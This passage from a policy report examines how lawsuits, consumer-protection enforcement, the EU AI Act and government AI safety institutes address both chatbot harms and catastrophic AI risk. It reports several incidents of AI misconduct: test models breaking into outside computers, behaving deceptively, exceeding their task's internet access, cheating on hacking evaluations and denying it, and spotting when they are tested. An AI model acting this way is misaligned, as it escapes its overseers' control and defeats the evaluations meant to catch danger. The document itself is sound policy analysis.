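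Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have followed, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). One set of parents alleges that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their epileptic daughter to reduce the medication keeping her alive, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

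A lawsuit over a mass shooting may prove especially relevant to catastrophic risks. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts decide that developers do have such a duty, companies will need staff who can judge whether a user is dangerous, and a way to reach the police quickly. Those arrangements could also help to stop someone using a model to develop a pathogen. However, they would reduce everyone else's privacy and probably produce many false alarms.

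### State laws on companion chatbots

Lawsuits can pressure companies to design safer chatbots, but courts normally examine a design only after someone has been hurt. New York and California have passed laws that apply before any harm occurs.

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. They must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

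California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. When companies know that a user is a child, they must suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their procedures and how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

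These laws address some consequences of sycophancy without regulating sycophancy itself. A chatbot could remind a user every three hours that it is not human and still keep agreeing that his neighbours are spying on him. Neither law requires an independent test before release or gives officials access to the model. California's suicide prevention office will receive counts of referrals, but it cannot tell from them how many dangerous conversations a company missed.

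The duty to have a working procedure for dangerous conversations is the most transferable part. A legislature could require a similar procedure for conversations about making pathogens. The reminders and breaks have no obvious use outside companion chatbots.

### Consumer-protection law reaches frontier safety

The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, began studying companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they tested for harm to children and how they made money from keeping users engaged. The orders did not require the companies to make their chatbots safer.

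A year later the FTC was also asking about the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents about security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy policies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the subpoenas followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

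The FTC did not need a new law for this, because it can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company tells customers that its model is safe while its own tests suggest otherwise, that may be deceptive. A practice may be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because the injury only has to be likely, the FTC can act before anyone has been injured.

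Unlike the imaginary advertising regulator in section 1, the FTC can demand internal records and question executives. But its powers are poorly suited to some of the most serious risks. A company that uses a dangerous model only internally has not sold it to consumers or advertised it as safe. A deception case also depends on what the company promised, so a developer could reduce its legal risk by promising less. The FTC's staff are mainly lawyers and economists, who would need outside help to judge whether a model was likely to escape human control.

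The FTC also moves slowly for an AI emergency. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The FTC sent subpoenas twelve weeks later, although Walker reported that its investigation had started before the disclosure. Its impartiality is also in doubt. Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and it is the only company the FTC has named as receiving demands for testimony.

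State attorneys general have connected chatbot harms and frontier safety even more directly. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Sycophancy was central to its case, which alleged that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions because longer conversations were profitable, as ArcaMax reported. In September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, citing new reports of security incidents at AI companies and so using a case that began with chatbot users to seek quick action on broader dangers.

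Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached people to hurt themselves and others, and that OpenAI had created rogue agents that hacked other companies. Idaho's complaint mentioned "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and had found nothing else close to the July break-in, Fortune reported. By then, 15 states had demanded answers about the break-in, and the Alabama Attorney General was investigating whether it violated the state's consumer-protection laws. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November.

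The same officials are using the same laws, and in some cases the same lawsuits, against both harmful chatbot conversations and agents that escaped their limits, which is good evidence that work on one carries over to the other. Consumer-protection laws long predate chatbots, but the chatbot cases gave attorneys general practice in applying them to AI. The cases also brought forward a group of injured people whose stories voters could easily understand.

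It is less clear whether these powers will produce results in time. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta over harm to children in 2023, but the company did not agree to stronger protections until August 2026, in a settlement worth $18 billion. A court can grant an injunction much sooner, but the state first has to persuade a judge that the danger is serious enough.

### What liability can do about unintended behaviour

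An important advantage of product liability for dealing with AI is that plaintiffs don't have to prove that a developer wanted its model to misbehave or knew that it would. If courts treat dangerous behaviour as a design defect, the reasoning they apply to a chatbot that encourages a suicide could also apply to an agent that damages a hospital's computers. The prospect of such cases gives developers a reason to look for defects before release.

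Lawsuits may also discourage AI companies from being open about what they find. OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become too agreeable helped other people understand the problem, but PPC Land reported that Florida then used the admission against the company in court. AI companies have no well-established equivalent of aviation's confidential reporting system, so their lawyers may advise them to publish less. Regulators could protect reports about near misses while still letting injured people sue.

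Like fraud reimbursement, liability is least useful when the harm is irreversible or costs more than the company can pay. After a global catastrophe, there might be no functioning court to award compensation. To address these limits, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, large enough to reflect the much greater harm that the same conduct risked. A developer would then pay something for taking a catastrophic risk, even if the catastrophe never happened. But courts would have to estimate that risk from very little evidence, and they could act only after a smaller case arose.

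Requirements to test models avoid that problem because they apply before anyone is hurt. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. Their requests included letting independent experts evaluate models before release and publish the findings without the company's approval. If legislatures made this compulsory, the experts could use the same access to test whether a model deceives its developers or resists shutdown.

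## How the EU AI Act came to cover systemic risk

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to test them for dangers such as loss of control or help with making weapons, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that don't. The law that the Commission proposed in 2021 dealt with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, and had none of these requirements. Because a law about everyday harms became one of the first to cover catastrophic risks, its history is a good place to look for carry-over in legislation.

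### A law about uses

In April 2021 the Commission proposed to regulate AI according to what people used it for, and sorted uses into four tiers.

| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment | A ban |
| High-risk | Screening job applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and checks before sale |
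| Transparency | Chatbots | A duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

The Commission adapted the draft AI Act's system of checks from EU product safety law, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explained in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). A company that makes lifts or toys has to check them against safety requirements before selling them, and authorities can order unsafe ones off the market. This system works well when everyone knows what the product is for.

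The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The same model can write a poem, rank job applicants and answer questions about viruses. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that a model with no fixed purpose is hard to place in any tier. Under the original design, a small firm that used one to rank applicants would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, although only the developer knew how it had trained the model. No tier covered a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, because nobody sells a model for that purpose.

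Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and Uuk is its head of European policy.

### How legislators added a chapter on models

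Most EU laws need the agreement of the Council, where national governments sit, and the elected Parliament. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested in November 2021 that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, and France developed the idea the following year. On 6 December 2022 the Council adopted a position with a new section on general-purpose AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so governments had done nearly all of this work before its release. The Council mainly wanted to apply some of the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk products, and it did not single out the most capable models.

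In June 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, Parliament went further and proposed separate duties for developers of foundation models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products. Gstrein and colleagues say the aim was to find problems early in development, whatever the model's eventual use. Their examples include language bias, unreliable performance and weak cybersecurity, which are mostly present-day harms.

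The plan nearly failed that autumn. On 10 November Germany, France and Italy came out strongly against it, as Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* recounts, and the Council favoured codes of conduct instead. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reported in *Byte by byte* (2023) that large technology companies were also lobbying against the rules. The negotiators eventually agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, judged that Parliament's approach had mostly prevailed.

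By the final deal in December 2023, people were also discussing catastrophic risks. Arab News' *EU reaches a deal on the world’s first comprehensive AI rules* (2023) mentioned researchers' warnings that powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make bioweapons. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Act entered into force that August.

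### Which models the stricter rules cover

The stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". In the Act, systemic risk roughly means the risk that the most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale damage to public health, safety, rights or society across the EU.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. In designating a model, the Commission must consider factors such as its size and the quality of its training data.

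A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, using text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust it. This gives a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

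The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would fall below it with fewer than about 107 billion parameters.

The main advantage of this rule is that officials can learn about a model before anyone has used it or been harmed by it, because developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building a model of this kind. None of the chatbot laws or lawsuits in the previous section gives officials such early notice.

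However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) questions whether the Act's approach will keep working as developers rely less on larger initial training runs. The Act's count of computing power includes later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, but not the computing a finished model uses when it works longer on an answer, even though this can make the model considerably more capable. The Commission can change the threshold or designate particular models, but officials first have to notice that a model is dangerous.

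Specialised biology models, such as the protein model ESM3, are harder to classify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that ESM3's status is unclear because the Commission's guidelines partly define a general-purpose model by its ability to handle language. The guidelines probably include this requirement because officials had chatbots in mind when they defined "general-purpose". The paper suggests that the Commission drop the requirement or designate ESM3 directly. Otherwise, developers of biology models could escape rules that exist partly to prevent biological weapons.

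The class of covered models may also shrink at the lower end. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the Act that the class may change over time with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". This resembles the reasoning behind iterative deployment. It is more plausible for hacking than for pathogens, because defenders can repair the flaws an older model can find. Someone would also have to show that society had adapted, and Gandhi and colleagues found no agreed standard for judging that.

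### What developers have to do

Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft and tampering. They must report serious incidents, though the Act mostly defines these by harm that has already happened.

The Act says little about how to do any of this. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 after nearly a thousand companies, researchers and other participants had helped to draft it. Its safety and security chapter names four risks:

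- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning the use of AI to attack computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to the harms that courts and schools have dealt with, but an ordinary scam or student cheating would not count.

More than twenty companies have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they comply. Uuk argues that a code is easier to update than a law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. Using a code also means companies help write the standards by which the Commission judges them.

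### The AI Office's staff and powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office can also consult the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts in subjects such as capability testing, misuse and cyber offence, who can formally warn it about a risk. This makes the Office much better placed than the FTC to judge a danger.

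The EU still relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), three civil-society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations independently, including computing power figures and safety test results.

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, require access to a model for testing, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled, and fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission explainer, says the Office prefers to start with informal technical talks with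 developers and can use its formal powers if those fail.

Recall, the strongest of these powers, comes directly from product safety law. As with GPT-4o, it works only while the developer controls every copy, so nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### What the Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

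By then the Office was dealing with serious incidents from the summer, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked leading developers, among other things, whether they test their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October. In November the Commission sought more detail from both companies, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

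In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised that possibility in public in connection with specific incidents. In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

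More than four months after OpenAI disclosed its break-in, the Office had asked questions but had not publicly ordered either company to change anything. That is a reasonable pace for a new regulator building its first case, and the companies may have improved their practices because they knew it was watching. But that pace would be far too slow if a model were spreading between computers. The Office could in principle order restrictions faster, though it has never tried to do so.

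It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Product safety law generally applies once a company puts a product on the market, and the Act exempts research and development. Both sets of break-ins happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Office has no authority over them. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Act could also apply if the incidents were treated as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

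This dispute matters more than the size of any fine. Developers usually test their strongest models internally before release, so a loss of control could well begin then. If the exemption covers that period, the EU has experts, information and strong legal powers, but may not be allowed to use those powers until the model reaches the market.

### The Digital Omnibus and its timetables

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses, which had been the centre of the original proposal, and added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit material of people without their consent. The ban includes "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images.

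The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, according to figures cited in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

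| Rules | Starting point | When they take effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Models with systemic risk | Parliament's position, June 2023 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Nudification ban | Grok investigation, January 2026 | December 2026 |

Practical differences between the rules explain much of the timetable, so it does not show that the EU now takes catastrophes more seriously than discrimination at work. One office enforces the systemic-risk rules, which apply to a handful of companies. The high-risk rules cover a huge number of organisations, including banks, hospitals and employers, and depend on technical standards that were not ready and on authorities in 27 countries. A ban on one kind of app is simpler than either set of rules because it requires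 no standard for safe use.

The nudification ban took about eleven months, which shows how quickly the EU can change the Act when a harm is visible, the victims are easy to identify and hardly anyone will defend the product. If courts or the Commission decide that the research exemption protects companies whose models escape during tests, legislators will have to decide whether to amend the Act again, this time to address a danger that has so far produced few recognisable victims. At the same speed, an amendment prompted by the July break-in would take effect around June 2027.

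The delay also complicates the idea that institutions learn on small harms first. The European Commission gained power to act on loss of control sixteen months before most of the rules on everyday high-risk uses were due to apply, so experience enforcing those rules cannot have prepared anyone for systemic risk.

### Whether the original law made the difference

One explanation is that the catastrophic-risk rules became law because they were added to a bill on everyday harms. When ChatGPT appeared, the Commission's proposal was already nineteen months old, and the Council was about to settle its position. Legislators who became worried about powerful models could add a chapter to a bill that most of them already supported. The chapter also included copyright duties, which would have attracted people who weren't concerned about bioweapons. A separate law would have had to start from the beginning,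 and three of the EU's largest countries opposed strict rules for foundation models even as part of a popular bill. The United States had no comparable bill under way, and in September 2026 OpenAI's Lehane was still asking Congress for mandatory national rules.

The other explanation is that separate advocacy deserves most of the credit. The high-risk tier contained nothing about loss of control or biological weapons, and regulators did not come to those subjects through work on hiring software. Campaigners and researchers raised them, and ChatGPT made politicians pay attention. On this view, the new chapter fits badly into a product safety law. The research exemption is the best evidence, since a law designed to prevent loss of control would probably have started with what happens inside the laboratory. Gstrein and colleagues likewise call the result a hybrid.

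The Future of Life Institute had already raised the problem in 2021, and the Council had a section on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT could have had much influence. Uuk's account deserves some caution, because he helped to shape these provisions and has reason to emphasise his organisation's foresight, but the timing of the Council's section supports him on this point. The warnings before 2022 seem to have put general-purpose AI on the agenda, while the stricter duties for the most capable models came only after ChatGPT.

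The two explanations are compatible, since campaigners supplied most of the content and the existing bill gave them a way to get it passed. Nobody can know whether a separate law would have succeeded. Parliament's 523 votes were for the whole Act, so they do not show how many members would have supported the systemic-risk duties alone.

This history gives some support to OpenAI's case for gradual release. ChatGPT, a weak but popular model, made powerful AI a political subject while the stakes were still fairly low, and legislators used the time to create an office with unusually strong powers. They were responding more to ChatGPT's popularity and to predictions about later models than to experience of dealing with harm. They inherited a bill and a majority because the Commission had started work before most voters had heard of the technology.

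Experience with present-day harms may now start to carry over to work on systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also enforces the transparency rules and prohibitions for AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and for those built into the largest online platforms. A complaint about fake nude images from Grok could therefore reach the same office that asks xAI about loss of control. Staff could learn how a company keeps its records and how quickly it obeys an order. But public complaints will probably far outnumber warnings about dangerous models, and could take up most of the staff's time. The Office could guard against this by reserving its 38 safety specialists for the most capable models. In July, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI similarly urged it to concentrate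 on the few companies that build them.

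## Where government AI safety institutes came from

The EU's AI Office has safety specialists because legislators added a chapter to a law on everyday harms. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each set up an institute to study advanced AI, without waiting for a new law. These institutes employ some of the officials best able to judge whether a model is dangerous, but that ability mostly did not come from dealing with everyday harms. ChatGPT got politicians' attention, but they worried mainly about where the technology was heading, and the institutes drew more on AI research, technical standards and national security than on work with chatbot users or fraud victims.

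### From a taskforce to the Bletchley summit

The British government announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and gave it an initial £100 million. Ministers wanted it to study AI's dangers, find uses for AI in public services, and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, it kept the research and testing. The work on public services and British capabilities stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

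The change came at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, which opened with demonstrations by the taskforce. According to the AI Safety Institute's third progress report, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration focused mainly on dangers from the most advanced models, such as misuse and loss of control, but also recognised effects on fairness and privacy. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* reports that the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind agreed to work with the new institute.

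The founding document is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In its foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Sputnik hurt nobody in 1957, but it alarmed Americans because a rocket that could launch it could also carry a warhead. Donelan was likewise reacting to what ChatGPT implied about later systems, and she defined the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI.

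The document set four priorities for testing, and for three of them it indicated whose expertise the institute would use.

| Priority | Examples | Expertise to draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biological and chemical science, disinformation | Specialists inside and outside government |
| Effects on society | Psychological impacts, privacy, bias, discrimination | Organisations already studying these subjects |
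| Security of AI systems | Ways round a model's safeguards | Safety-critical infrastructure and auditing |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-copying, adapting to human intervention | None named |

Everyday harms were therefore part of the mandate from the start. The document mentioned chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions, the year before Sewell Setzer's death. But ministers built the institute's staff around the taskforce's new research team rather than the bodies that already worked on such harms. One of those bodies, a government unit called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had studied subjects such as biased algorithms since 2018, and the institute was to build on its work. There was no established field to draw on for loss of control.

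### What the new British name changed

In February 2025 Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI, including making child sexual abuse images.

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) attributes the new name to a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. That seems inconsistent with the founding document, which already included both. It would be more accurate to say that the government removed some present-day harms, including bias, and added others, including crime.

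The AI Security Institute still does some research on ordinary users. Its featured research includes a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. The study is relevant to fraud and political manipulation, and also to whether a future model could persuade its operators not to switch it off.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and whose secretariat the institute helps provide, similarly narrowed its scope. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable models.

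### An institute inside a standards agency

There is a stronger case in the United States that earlier work on present-day harms helped the new institute. The Commerce Department put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST had begun writing a general framework for managing AI risks in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and published it in January 2023. The framework covers harmful bias and privacy as well as safety and security. The new institute could therefore use NIST's existing methods, industry contacts and reputation for neutrality.

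President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), two days before the Bletchley summit. It covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as weapons and models that might evade human control, and it gave NIST much of the work on testing guidelines. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, far less than Britain had provided.

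President Trump rescinded the order on the first day of his second term. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems.

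Lutnick's announcement did not mention discrimination or loss of control. Its use of the word "demonstrable" may matter more than either omission. An agency that waits until it can demonstrate a risk will have plenty of work on hacking, because models already hack, but less reason to prepare for a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen on a large scale.

CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, described how NASA was rushing to obey an order from Trump to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*.

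Some other countries relied even more heavily on existing technology bodies. Japan opened its institute in 2024 within a state agency that also works on cybersecurity and tests computer engineers' skills. Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, a university centre founded in 2022 to research subjects such as privacy, and South Korea placed its institute in a public electronics laboratory. These are the clearest cases of AI safety work growing out of older digital policy. But American companies build the most capable models, so these three institutes are less likely to see a dangerous one early.

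### How the institutes test models

Testing before release starts when a developer gives the institute access to a model. To assess misuse, testers may ask the model to break into a practice network, or to solve problems that would hold up a beginner in a virology laboratory, and record how far it gets. Other testers try to get past its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are requests phrased so that the model answers questions it should refuse. The testers report their findings to the developer. The institutes have published some of their methods so that others can repeat the tests.

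In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. They add that safety nonprofits worldwide have adopted its testing tools, and that it has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than companies do. In 2025 the institute said it had recruited more than 100 technical staff.

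The American centre's testing has also led a developer to change its product. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that government testers can find weaknesses a developer has missed. It is weaker evidence that they can influence developers, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix them. Persuading a company to hold back a profitable model would be much harder.

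Some of the institutes' most useful results are about the AI industry as a whole rather than a single product. The British institute found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government that restricts a closed model because it is too good at hacking therefore has perhaps half a year to prepare before a similar model is freely available.

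Testing is also becoming less reliable. The British institute gave five frontier models a set of hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Bengio and colleagues found that models now recognise more often when someone is testing them, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. The founding document could name no existing expertise for this kind of problem.

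### Testing without legal powers

The British institute is not a regulator. Its founders gave it no responsibility for release decisions and did not want it to certify any model as safe. The government asked companies for access, and the leading ones agreed.

That arrangement began to fail in September 2026. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. The EU's AI Office can demand access but has far less testing experience.

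In August the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in a hacking evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. Testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents misused it. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. The National Cyber Security Centre, which protects Britain against cyberattacks, helped. By 1 October the institute was able to resume most testing.

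This looks like the cycle of adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues describe, completed in a couple of months by people who understood the problem. It also shows that experts in dangerous AI are still vulnerable to it, since a small loss of control happened in the institute's own tests even though its staff study loss of control for a living.

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had them publish the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human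 control, calls for global action*). They also wrote that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

So Britain has officials who can see a danger coming and explain it directly to the head of government, but who still have no lawful way to stop it. Burnham responded mostly with diplomacy and voluntary measures. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) asks companies to be open about risks and offers them independent evaluation by the institute. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, although the practices it helps to develop could later become formal standards.

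The institute's funding, at least, seems secure. In 2023 the government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the need remained. The latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of that will go to the institute.

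### American testing moves towards the security agencies

American policy changed in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. The order requires only that officials consult NIST, and it prohibits using the scheme to create a licensing system.

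A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. A specialised model that could help design a biological virus, or a model that deceived its operators, would fall outside the scheme if it was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety to AI security. It also warns of gaps if large developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. Earlier agreements had given NIST access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, before and after release, but did not include every frontier developer.

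Outsiders can now check much less of this work. Days after the order, the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Liu suggests that government-funded research centres, which already handle secret work, could check the assessments.

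Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of whether a model can attack a power grid is also useful to attackers. But secrecy also prevents foreign institutes and rival developers from learning from the assessments, and aviation became safer partly because airlines could learn from one another's near misses.

The centre may also be losing some of its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move would bring them closer to people who can act on their warnings, but also to politicians who may not want to hear those warnings.

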